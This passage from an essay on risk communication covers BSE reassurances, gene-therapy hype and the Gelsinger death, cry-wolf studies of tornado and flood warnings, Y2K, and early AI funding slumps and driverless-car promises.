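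If that carries over to nuclear power, a failed assurance does most of its damage among the undecided. In polls after Three Mile Island that offered the option, about one in three people said they had not made up their mind. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents also said what would help maintain their trust in regulation: labels on modified products, public consultation, a test that could detect modified ingredients, and making biotechnology companies liable for any damage. The American nuclear industry, by contrast, would not accept full liability in 1957 and made government insurance a condition of building plants.

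## Beef and gene therapy in the 1990s: false reassurance and oversold cures

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and vouched for its safety, so it is hard to tell which did more to damage public trust in the commission. Two episodes from the 1990s separate false reassurance from overselling more clearly. In Britain, ministers and officials insisted for years that beef was safe to eat, though nobody was selling a new technology. In the United States, researchers and companies exaggerated how close gene therapy was to curing people, and a volunteer died in a trial whose investigators had not promptly reported signs of danger.

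### British beef, 1986 to 1996

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal disease that leaves microscopic holes in a cow's brain. It spread through British herds in cattle feed that contained meat and bone meal from other animals. Sheep have long had a similar disease, scrapie, and people had eaten infected sheep for at least 200 years without apparent harm. The best-known human disease of this kind, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), is very rare.

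Government vets were secretive about BSE from the start. Reviewing the official inquiry in the London Review of Books, the microbiologist Hugh Pennington writes that the head pathologist at the government's veterinary laboratory marked his first memo on the disease "Confidential" in December 1986. The next year a senior official stopped a government vet from publishing an account of it, citing exports and "political implications". Ministers did not tell the public that some civil servants were worried about human health, although they knew of these worries by 24 February 1988, as the agriculture minister Nick Brown later told the House of Commons (UK Parliament, 2001).

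In 1988 the government asked a working party under the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood to assess the danger. It included nobody who had worked on scrapie or related diseases. Southwood later explained that its members wanted to avoid people involved in the controversy over the cause of those diseases. The group accepted the theory that BSE was scrapie in cattle, and in 1989 it called the risk to humans remote. It added that the evidence was thin and that the implications would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong. For the next seven years people cited the conclusion as if it were a scientific certainty. One of the most important tests of the theory, feeding scrapie-infected material to cows, did not begin until 1997.

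As a precaution, the government banned the suspect feed, and in November 1989 it banned the organs most likely to carry infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. But in 1990 vets diagnosed a domestic cat with a disease that turned out to be BSE. Richard Lacey and Stephen Dealler, microbiologists in Leeds, argued that if BSE could infect another species, it might also infect people. According to The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), officials did not conceal the growing evidence that BSE behaved differently from scrapie, but they failed to tell the public that transmission to humans now looked more likely.

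The reassurances continued regardless. The agriculture minister John Gummer offered his small daughter a burger in front of television cameras. In February 1994 another minister told Parliament that beef could be "safely eaten by anyone, both adults and children", including hospital patients. In October 1995 the government's own expert committee noted that four farmers with BSE in their herds had developed CJD. The committee found this difficult to explain by chance, as an MP reminded the Commons in a January debate (UK Parliament, 1996).

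On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that the committee had identified a new pattern of CJD in ten people under 42. He said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban on cattle organs (UK Parliament, 1996). An MP then asked whether earlier scientific advice had ruled this out. Dorrell replied that scientists had found no evidence of a link but had always recognised that there might be one (UK Parliament, 1996). This was a roughly accurate description of the scientists' advice, but ministers had been giving the public a much simpler message.

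Dorrell also relayed the committee's view that the risk from eating beef was now probably extremely small, and the chief medical officer's statement that he would keep eating it. This assurance may well have been better founded than the earlier ones, because the government was tightening its controls, but the public had no easy way to know that. Officials had called beef safe when they knew little about BSE, when the cat fell ill and when the farmers died, so people could learn very little about the beef from hearing it again.

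### What the Phillips inquiry found

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led an inquiry into BSE that reported on 26 October 2000. By then doctors had identified 85 definite or probable cases of the new disease, variant CJD, and 80 of the patients had died. According to the government's statement on the main conclusions (UK Parliament, 2000), the inquiry found that ministers and officials had not lied, because they sincerely believed the risk was remote. It also found that they had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake. After the announcement of March 1996 the public felt betrayed, and confidence in official statements about risk became "a further casualty of BSE".

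Phillips judged the officials' honesty from files and testimony that the public had not seen. To the public, a sincere official who leaves out the doubts looks much like a dishonest one. Elsewhere Phillips described the aim of the official approach as "sedation", though he did not consider it lying.

The reassurance also weakened the precautions that were supposed to justify it. Phillips found that nobody had told the people enforcing the rules that human lives might depend on them, and that the widespread belief that the risk was remote made enforcement less rigorous. In the January 1996 debate, an MP said that ministers were blaming leftover contaminated feed for 22,000 cases in cattle born after the feed ban. Officials took more than three years to advise English schools against dissecting cows' eyes, partly because the ban on cattle brains did not mention eyes. Phillips criticised the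 English and Scottish chief medical officers for vouching for beef without saying that its safety depended on the controls working.

In 1990 a committee of MPs disparaged Lacey, and officials found his media appearances unwelcome. The inquiry judged him more favourably. Phillips thought that some of Lacey's conclusions were speculative or extreme and that some had proved wrong, but that many had held up and that the public concern he caused had been beneficial. Dealler recalled telling Lacey that he was being too aggressive to be effective, and later deciding that Lacey had been right to go through the media.

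The main institutional response was to let outsiders see the advice behind official assurances. The Labour government elected in 1997 set up the Food Standards Agency, whose board meets in public and which has a legal right to publish its advice whether or not ministers agree. The government also put consumer representatives on scientific advisory committees, and under new guidelines, departments were to publish the scientific advice they received. The Independent quoted a related recommendation from Phillips that a committee should not water down its assessment of a risk for fear of causing alarm.

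How much officials learned is less clear. In 2001 Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the inquiry's three members, complained that the people handling that year's foot and mouth outbreak had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations. Just Food reported that he feared its enormous report would become a "£26m doorstop".

### Gene therapy's early promises

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, often carried by a modified virus called a vector. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, gave the first patients gene-modified cells in 1990. By June 1995, an NIH committee had approved 106 trials, and 597 people had taken part. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the field, and companies were probably spending more.

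The NIH's director appointed a panel, chaired by Orkin and Motulsky, to decide whether the money was well spent. Their *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (1995) stated that no trial had definitively shown that gene therapy helped patients. Existing vectors delivered genes to too few cells, and researchers did not understand well enough how the body reacted to them. Many trials also lacked controls or clearly defined outcomes, so they would have taught researchers little whether or not the treatment worked.

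Most of these trials were small, early experiments on safety and feasibility, so the lack of proven benefit did not mean that gene therapy had failed. The panel complained that researchers and their academic, federal and industrial sponsors had talked as though it was already succeeding. Such hype could harm even people who never joined a trial. The panel worried that people with cystic fibrosis might neglect their lungs while waiting for a cure, or that couples at risk of having a child with a fatal genetic disorder might count on a treatment that did not exist.

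The panel still thought gene therapy had extraordinary long-term potential and that trials should continue. It asked for more basic research, stricter trial design and more restraint in public claims. The panel had compared gene therapy's promise with its progress, a step in van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, before any disaster forced it to.

Some in industry objected. Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* quotes Alan Smith, head of research at the biotechnology company Genzyme, who agreed that the field needed more basic research and that hype did not help, but added that "part of running a business is getting funded". The panel had warned about the same incentive, saying that companies could use premature trials and uncritical reports of results to attract investment. Brown also spoke to James Wilson, who directed the University of Pennsylvania's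 Institute for Human Gene Therapy and had founded the gene therapy company Genovo. Wilson predicted that academic and commercial programmes would react differently to the report.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In the same month as the panel's report, the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy trials approved one at Wilson's institute by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. The trial was for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a rare inherited disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia properly. Steinbrook explains in *The Gelsinger Case* that the researchers wanted to find a safe dose and did not expect the volunteers to benefit. They chose adults with a mild form of the disease instead of dying infants, partly because adults could give their own informed consent. Some committee members had doubted that it was wise to expose fairly healthy people to the trial's risks.

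Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had largely controlled his disease with diet and drugs. On 13 September 1999 he became the second person to receive the trial's highest dose. His immune system reacted severely to the vector, and he died four days later. It was the first death that doctors attributed directly to gene transfer.

Investigators found that Gelsinger's liver had been working too poorly on the day of the infusion for him to qualify. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough to require pausing the trial, but the researchers had not immediately told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such research. They had also been slow to report that some monkeys had died after receiving the vector, and the consent form did not mention the deaths. Those monkeys had received more than 15 times Gelsinger's dose relative to body weight, while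 monkeys given a dose like his had only minor liver damage. The university maintained that nobody could have foreseen his death, but the volunteers had still not received information they might reasonably have wanted.

Genovo was paying Wilson's institute more than $4 million a year, and Wilson and his family owned 30% of the company. Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision. The consent form disclosed, unusually for the time, that he, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in success, but it gave no amounts.

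For some months after Gelsinger's death, his father, Paul, defended the researchers. His conversations with one of the investigators had led him to believe the treatment was working. He changed his mind in December 1999 at a public NIH meeting, where he learned, he later wrote, that "there was never any efficacy in humans". Orkin and Motulsky had reported the lack of proven benefit four years earlier, but the family had evidently not heard about it. Paul concluded that the researchers had not told him everything, and he stopped trusting them.

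The FDA shut down all trials at Wilson's institute in January 2000. After regulators reminded researchers elsewhere of their duty to report serious adverse events, the NIH received nearly 700 reports, some of them about deaths before Gelsinger's. The treatment may not have caused many of these events, since some trials enrolled people who were already dying. But the field's record had looked clean partly because researchers hadn't reported them, so it was poor evidence of safety.

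Regulators tightened their monitoring and in 2004 opened a public database of gene therapy trials. The University of Pennsylvania restricted researchers from holding large stakes in companies that sponsored their trials. In 2005 the university and the Children's National Medical Center, a partner in the trial, each agreed to pay just over $500,000 to settle the government's civil claims, without admitting them. Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with human subjects until 2010 and agreed to lecture and write about the lessons of the trial.

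Master and Resnik (2013), in *Hype and Public Trust in Science*, cite a 2009 article by Wilson, among other work, for the argument that hype led researchers to try gene transfer in patients before they understood how their vectors interacted with the body. That fits the panel's 1995 diagnosis, but it does not establish that hype caused this death. Master and Resnik also point to weak oversight as a possible cause of premature trials, and a researcher can fail to report a bad result without any pressure from expectations.

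The field eventually recovered. The panel had noted that organ and bone marrow transplants became accepted treatments only after more than two decades of frequent failures, and gene therapy took about as long. In 2017 the FDA approved its first gene therapies, including Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness. In 2019 it approved Zolgensma for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that can kill infants. Zolgensma carries its gene in a different kind of virus, which Wilson's laboratory had isolated after the trial. Funders and regulators had evidently not given up on gene therapy for good, though the approvals are weak evidence of what the wider public thought of it.

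### Does hype use up trust in science?

Donna Shalala, the US health secretary when Gelsinger died, warned that public support for gene therapy would "evaporate" if researchers could not guarantee patients' safety. Many writers on biotechnology claim more broadly that exaggerated promises alone are enough to erode public support. In their account, people expect too much, feel let down, and withdraw first their trust and then their support.

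Master and Resnik looked for evidence but found no published study showing that hype had this effect. The one relevant study they found suggested that hype may not sway the public so easily. They considered the argument logical but untested, and difficult to test. Researchers would probably have to follow people for years and account for which exaggerated claims they had seen and what they already believed. They would also have to specify whose trust they meant, and in what, since someone can trust university scientists and distrust the companies that fund them. Slovic's trust asymmetry does not supply the missing evidence, because his students rated news about how well a nuclear plant was run, not news about unfulfilled promises.

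Other writers have since cited the paper as support for the claim. Citing Master and Resnik, Sobkowicz (2026) writes in *Below the Surface* that "hype spends down public trust" and that the disappointment attaches to science as a whole. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) also cites them when it warns that unfulfilled promises could further erode trust. Master and Resnik do describe that worry, but these citations leave out their main point, that nobody had shown it to be justified, much as Southwood's caveats about BSE were dropped.

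Sobkowicz's other evidence supports the narrower claim that exaggeration is common. In one study he cites, a third or more of 462 university press releases overstated the research they described. Yet a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries found moderately high trust in scientists. Lupia, Allison and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, found that Americans' confidence in science was high compared with their confidence in other institutions. These surveys don't show that hype is harmless, since trust might have been higher without it, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that decades of hype have left people with little trust in science as a whole.

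Distrust varies much more by topic. About 7% of people worldwide disagree that vaccines are safe, but in France the figure is 33%. Sobkowicz thinks much of the loss of trust is limited to certain subjects and blames political polarisation, which is a different explanation from broken promises.

There is better evidence that people discount sources with something to gain. In a 2013 British survey described in *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks*, 66% of people had a great deal of trust or complete trust in university scientists, compared with 34% for government scientists and 32% for industry scientists. *The commercialization of university-based research* cites an Australian study in which support for stem cell research fell when a private organisation did the work with private money. People in these studies were reacting to who employed or paid the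 scientists, not to exaggerated claims.

The low British figure for government scientists cannot be firmly attributed to BSE. The survey took place 17 years after Dorrell's announcement, and without a comparable figure from before 1996 it cannot show whether trust fell. Industry scientists scored about the same, even though they had not run the beef campaign. Phillips found that confidence in official statements about risk had suffered, but he did not quantify the damage.

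If he was right, though, distrust in Britain spread from beef to other subjects because the same government spoke about all of them. Gene therapy had no single spokesman, and a patient who distrusted Wilson could still believe another hospital. How far distrust spreads would then depend more on how much else the speaker has to vouch for than on how exaggerated the original claim was. This is plausible, but testing it would require asking people about several of a speaker's claims before and after one of them failed.

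## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

British officials played down the danger from beef partly because they were afraid of causing panic. People who give warnings worry instead that if the harm doesn't come, nobody will listen next time. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who lies about a wolf so often that the villagers ignore him when one appears. Unlike the boy's, most real false alarms come from people who honestly thought the danger was worth mentioning.

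The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the fable in the laboratory, and research on the subject still starts from his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how he threatened people with painful shocks, then cancelled them, and found that every false alarm made the warnings less believable. But a person can believe a siren less and still go down to the basement when it sounds, since that takes only a few minutes. Much of the evidence on whether false alarms change what people do comes from tornadoes.

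### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning for a specific area and period when its forecasters think a tornado has formed or is about to form. If no tornado touches down in that area during that period, the agency counts the warning as a false alarm. The share of warnings that are false alarms, called the false-alarm ratio, is about three-quarters.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared the false-alarm ratio across the country with casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. If false alarms caused that difference, they are a serious danger. But Simmons and Sutter had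 no data on how people responded to warnings, and places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that their analysis missed.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on telephone interviews with 804 residents of 17 places that had a tornado or a warning between 2008 and 2010. The interviews took place within a few weeks of each event and covered what residents had done in response. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The estimates imply that a 10-percentage-point increase in the ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

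Yet these residents had little idea how often their warnings were false. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% of them rated false alarms at 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. The official ratio did not predict a resident's rating once the researchers allowed for other factors, and the rating did not predict behaviour. But residents who trusted their local forecasters more tended to think that false alarms were rarer.

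Oddly, the false alarm ratio seemed to affect what people did but not what they thought the ratio was. People may learn from false alarms without counting them. Another explanation is that the 804 interviews came from only 17 places, which gives only 17 ratios to compare, so a few places where people rarely shelter for some unrelated reason could produce the result. Only 11% of the telephone numbers yielded an interview, and almost a third of the respondents were over 65. Trainor and colleagues thought they had the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms affect protective behaviour, but they urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

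The caution was justified, because a larger study did not find the same thing. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. As in the earlier study, respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual ratios. People who thought false alarms were more common were *more* likely to take shelter. One guess is that people who pay close attention to the weather both notice false alarms and act on warnings.

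### Experiments and floods

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment that avoided comparing counties by assigning groups different false alarm rates. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads overnight, using a temperature forecast and a recommendation from a decision aid. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Groups whose aid gave very many false alarms made worse decisions, but so did groups whose aid gave very few. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both people's decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

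A very low rate of false alarms can be harmful because, with the same forecasting skill, it usually means warning less often and missing more real events. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, studied the two kinds of error separately. They gave 2,000 people in Britain 500 points, worth £5, at the start of each of ten imaginary seasons. An extreme season would wipe out the points unless the participant had bought protection. Before each season, participants saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, labelled as a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated the most they would pay for protection. For nine seasons, one group had accurate forecasts, another had too many warnings and a third had too few. In the tenth, everyone had accurate forecasts.

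About 58% of the warnings in the over-warned group had been false, compared with 25% in the group with accurate forecasts. When a warning came in the tenth season, the over-warned group offered 305 points on average and the accurately warned group 330. This cry-wolf effect was small, about 8% or a fifth of a standard deviation. But it lasted: false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three. Participants who had experienced many missed events offered the most, 349 points. In all three groups, the stated probability affected offers more than the history of errors did, and over-warned participants still offered more when the forecast probability was higher.

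Like the tornado studies, studies of Japanese floods have produced mixed results. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties*, looked at 127 municipalities after the floods of 2018 and found more deaths, injuries and property losses where the false-alarm ratio was higher. They found no such pattern for missed floods. But Japan publishes few records of how its warnings turned out, so they had to infer each municipality's earlier ratio from figures for whole prefectures during the same floods.

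Two surveys asked people what share of warnings they thought were false alarms. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 997 residents of the flood-prone Kyushu region and found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among people who felt positive emotions, such as being at ease, after a false alarm. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of 419 residents of Chiba during a tropical storm in 2023, found no significant effect on any kind of protective action.

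### How the results might fit together

An effect as small as the one Hembach-Stunden and colleagues measured would explain much of this, because some surveys would detect it and others would miss it, especially if local differences in housing, storms and habits matter more. Such a small effect is harder to reconcile with up to 29% more deaths. A small change in behaviour might be enough, since a few people who fail to take cover can account for many of the deaths. But part of the link between false alarms and casualties probably comes from other differences between places.

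People also don't seem to keep track of how often warnings are false alarms. Trainor, Lim and Watanabe and their colleagues all found that the perceived false alarm ratio had little or no relation to the actual one. A 2015 online survey by Ripberger and colleagues, summarised by Kotani and colleagues, is an exception. Residents of areas with more false alarms and missed tornadoes did perceive more of both, trusted the National Weather Service less, and said they were less willing to respond to future warnings. This is the full sequence that the fable suggests, although the survey measured how people said they would respond, not how they did. The causation may also run the other way. Poortinga and Pidgeon found with genetically modified food that people tend to interpret events to fit their existing attitudes, so someone who distrusts a forecaster may remember more false alarms.

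The reason an alarm was false also matters. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm", 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakened or turned away. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of these people thought forecasters were lying. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie advises agencies to explain each false alarm publicly, because people who understand why it happened usually respond just as well to the next warning.

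In July 2020, maintenance workers in Carnation, a small city near Seattle, accidentally set off a siren and a recorded message that the dam upstream had failed. Residents spent over 40 minutes trying to escape a flood that wasn't coming. Seven more false alarms followed in four years. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and check before leaving, and the mayor said that when he drove to the evacuation site after later alarms, nobody joined him. But the director of the local senior centre said the alarms had left the centre better prepared. Responses were similarly divided after Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly announced an incoming ballistic missile in January 2018. At least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others planned to take more precautions next time.

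### Why a good warner is usually wrong

Even honest and skilful people will raise many false alarms if the harm they warn about is much worse than the precaution. Suppose a precaution prevents a harm 20 times as bad as the precaution itself. Taking it is then worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 1/20, or 5%. If warnings are issued at exactly that threshold, 19 out of 20 will be false alarms on average.

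*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to the fable. It values the response at $60, for an hour of six villagers' time, and the loss at $600, for three sheep. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his alarms could be false without any mistake on his part. The paper estimates that the villagers stopped responding at a false-alarm rate of about 67%, so the mistake may have been theirs.

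How often a good warner is wrong depends on how often she sees strong evidence. If every probability from 0 to 100% were equally common, someone who warned above 5% would be wrong slightly less than half the time. But when disasters are rare, most of the probabilities that justify a warning are low. Suppose a warner gives 80 warnings at 10% and 20 at 50%. Only 18 of the 100 come true, yet people would lose 100 units by heeding them all and 360 by ignoring them all.

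All this assumes that people respond to warnings, but Roulston and Smith also work out what a forecaster should do if people respond less as false alarms increase. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at a 5% probability gets 5% compliance. If precautions cost almost nothing compared with the harm and all probabilities are equally common, the best threshold is then about 58%. People then avoid about 38% of the losses, compared with about 5% at a 5% threshold. The UK's weather service was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather at the time, which would look far too high if everyone complied. But Roulston and Smith assumed this link between threshold and compliance for mathematical convenience, and the experiments suggest that real people are more forgiving of false alarms.

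The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had moved in the same direction by raising their threshold for warnings. This meant fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change, but his own 2009 results showed that false alarms and shorter notice had about equal effects on casualties. He and Sutter concluded that exchanging one kind of error for the other would not save lives. Better forecasting can reduce both false alarms and missed events. In Japan, new criteria helped to raise the share of flood warnings that came true from 17% in 2012 to 41% in 2017, while the share of floods that forecasters caught rose from 80% to 95%.

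### What a listener should learn from a quiet spell

A listener usually doesn't know how reliable a warner is, and false alarms are some evidence about that. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a warner's alarms come true 10% of the time or 1% of the time. The better warner would produce ten false alarms in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the worse one with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. After ten false alarms in a row, the probability she assigns to having the better warner should fall from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90), or about 28%.

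| What the listener has seen | Belief in the better warner | Chance that the next alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 5.5% |
| 3 uneventful warnings | 43% | 4.9% |
| 10 uneventful warnings | 28% | 3.5% |
| 10 uneventful warnings, then a true one | 79% | 8.1% |

If the harm is 20 times as bad as the burden of the precaution, she should stop responding after the third false alarm, when the chance that the next one is real drops below 5%. So the villagers may not have been foolish. But if the harm is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and she should respond to every alarm even though she increasingly doubts the warner. The stakes affect whether she should ignore the warnings, but not how much she should trust the warner.

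One true alarm should quickly restore the listener's trust, because the better warner is ten times as likely to produce one. Cancelling its effect would take about 24 more false alarms. True alarms count for so much here because they are so rare, which is the reverse of Slovic's trust asymmetry, in which good news counts for little. The calculation also assumes that the listener expects false alarms from a good warner. The villagers in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* don't. When the boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf and they find none, they conclude that his probability was wrong.

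### When the precautions work

Sometimes a predicted disaster doesn't happen because people heeded the warning. In the 1990s computer specialists warned about the "Y2K" problem, in which the many programs that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs in the United States alone, by the Commerce Department's estimate. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been hype.

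The quiet new year was much weaker evidence that the danger had not been real than they thought. Suppose a listener is 50% sure that such a danger is real, and that a real one would strike 90% of the time if nobody prepared but only 5% of the time after repairs. If nothing happens, her belief should fall to about 9% if nobody prepared, but only to 49% if everybody did.

To judge Y2K, she would have to look at other evidence. Programmers had found and fixed real date errors in working systems, and some that they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield got pregnant women's ages wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect Down's syndrome screening results. But countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and had few serious failures. They may have depended less on computers or benefited from repairs by foreign suppliers, but their experience still suggests that the predictions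 of general breakdown were hype.

### From storms to AI

Critics have accused people who warn about AI of crying wolf. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks it is a mistake to respond only by denying it. She notes that the phrase used to describe lying and now covers anyone who is openly alarmed about something that turns out fine. When people asked her whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf about some earlier model, she was tempted to say she knew of no such case, but that answer accepts that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. She argues that if a disaster would be 100 times as bad as taking the precaution, the precaution is worth taking even with up to 99 false alarms for each real one. People who fear embarrassment will wait until the danger is undeniable, which may be too late.

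Grace acknowledges that the same reasoning could excuse an alarmist forever. She proposes keeping detailed records of what people and movements predicted, with probabilities, and scoring them. This seems right, but it works only for warnings specific enough to score. Another problem is that people stand to lose different amounts. A shepherd who would lose the whole flock may want to warn at 1%, while neighbours who would lose less should respond only above 10%. Someone who would lose little if AI were delayed may similarly set the threshold for warning too low for everyone else. Stating the probability lets listeners apply their own threshold, and people made good use of it in both LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment and Hembach-Stunden's.

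The storm evidence applies only partly to AI. A tornado warning gives a place and a time, so people know within hours whether it was right. Many warnings about advanced AI have no deadline, and no one would survive to see a warning of human extinction proved right. A period without catastrophe should lower trust in a warner more if the warner gave a date and a high probability. For example, a listener might be undecided between a warner and a sceptic who sees no danger at all. If the warner gave a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, ten quiet years should lower her belief in the warner only from 50% to 47%. If the warner gave 90%, it should fall to 9%. Quiet years don't count against a warner who gave no date, but that warner has also said little that anyone can check.

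The responses that warnings call for also differ. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes and each household decides for itself, whereas delaying an AI system or passing a law is a much greater burden and falls to executives and legislators. None of these studies tested either group. Lim told Nautilus that even a dam failure may be too unlike a familiar storm for the tornado findings to apply. The National Weather Service is also a single source with a long record, while warnings about AI come from rival companies, academics and campaigners, and an audience may hold one source's failed prediction against all of them. The size of the effect in the tornado and flood studies is therefore a poor guide to its size for AI.

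The finding most likely to apply to AI is that people's impression of how often alarms have been false depends more on their trust in the speaker than on the record. If so, a widespread feeling that AI warners keep raising false alarms would be weak evidence that they do. Staying silent to protect one's credibility may not achieve much. In Roulston and Smith's model, raising the threshold for warning helps most when strong evidence is common and listeners are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. When strong evidence is rare and listeners are very intolerant, which is roughly the situation many AI warners fear, the best possible threshold reduces total costs by less than 5%.

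## Artificial intelligence before ChatGPT: two funding slumps and the driverless car

AI researchers failed to keep promises long before the present boom, but for decades the main judges of those promises were the officials who funded the research. They sharply cut funding twice, in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and researchers came to call such slumps AI winters. The broken promises were about what machines would be able to do, whereas developers of driverless cars promised the general public that an AI system would be safe and then built up a record that outsiders could check.

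### Promises to funders

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron, a simple learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After about 50 attempts it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a later version to be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest perceptrons could not learn certain elementary distinctions. Funding for the approach dwindled, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the decline.

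In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and the project's leader suggested that practical machine translation might be three to five years away. The American agencies paying for such work later asked a committee of scientists, known as ALPAC, to review it. In 1966 ALPAC reported that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". For more than a decade afterwards, the agencies funded almost no machine translation research.

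Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, a similar question about AI as a whole. He concluded in 1973 that no part of the field had produced the major impact researchers had promised. Methods that worked on toy problems needed impossibly many steps on real ones. The council then cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities.

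Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used one to configure computer orders and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan launched a national AI project in 1982, and the US military's research agency, DARPA, followed with a programme that cost about $1 billion over a decade. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed on unforeseen cases. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending soon afterwards. The projects it abandoned included a self-driving military vehicle.

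In both slumps, funders compared progress with what had been promised and withdrew funding, much as van Lente's promise-requirement cycle would suggest. They had expert advisers and could see the results. But nobody had asked them to believe that the technology was safe, so we can learn very little from these slumps about trust in safety claims.

A few people warned about dangerous machines in this period. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in the journal Science in 1960 that learning machines might develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, and might act too fast for anyone to intervene. He concluded that people should be sure the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie"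 and has no will of its own. He was disputing the logic of the warning, not complaining that AI had been oversold. Wiener was respected, and his last book on the subject won a National Book Award in 1965, but no sizeable research effort on the problem followed for decades.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that such a machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building one early. He was wrong about the timing, but his argument about control did not depend on it. Most readers seem to have treated his warning as speculation. The AI winters presumably made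 the danger look more remote, but nobody was measuring opinion on it.

### Safer than a human driver, and soon

With driverless cars, safety was a large part of what developers were selling. In October 2016 the carmaker Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware to drive themselves "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". Other companies argued that people cause most crashes, so replacing the driver would save lives. They also gave dates:

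| Company | What it announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2012, self-driving cars for ordinary people within five years | Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford | In 2016, a ride service with fully driverless cars in 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, shut down in 2022 |
| Tesla | In 2016, a hands-free drive across the United States by the end of 2017; in 2019, a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |
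| General Motors | In 2017, robotaxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022; General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |

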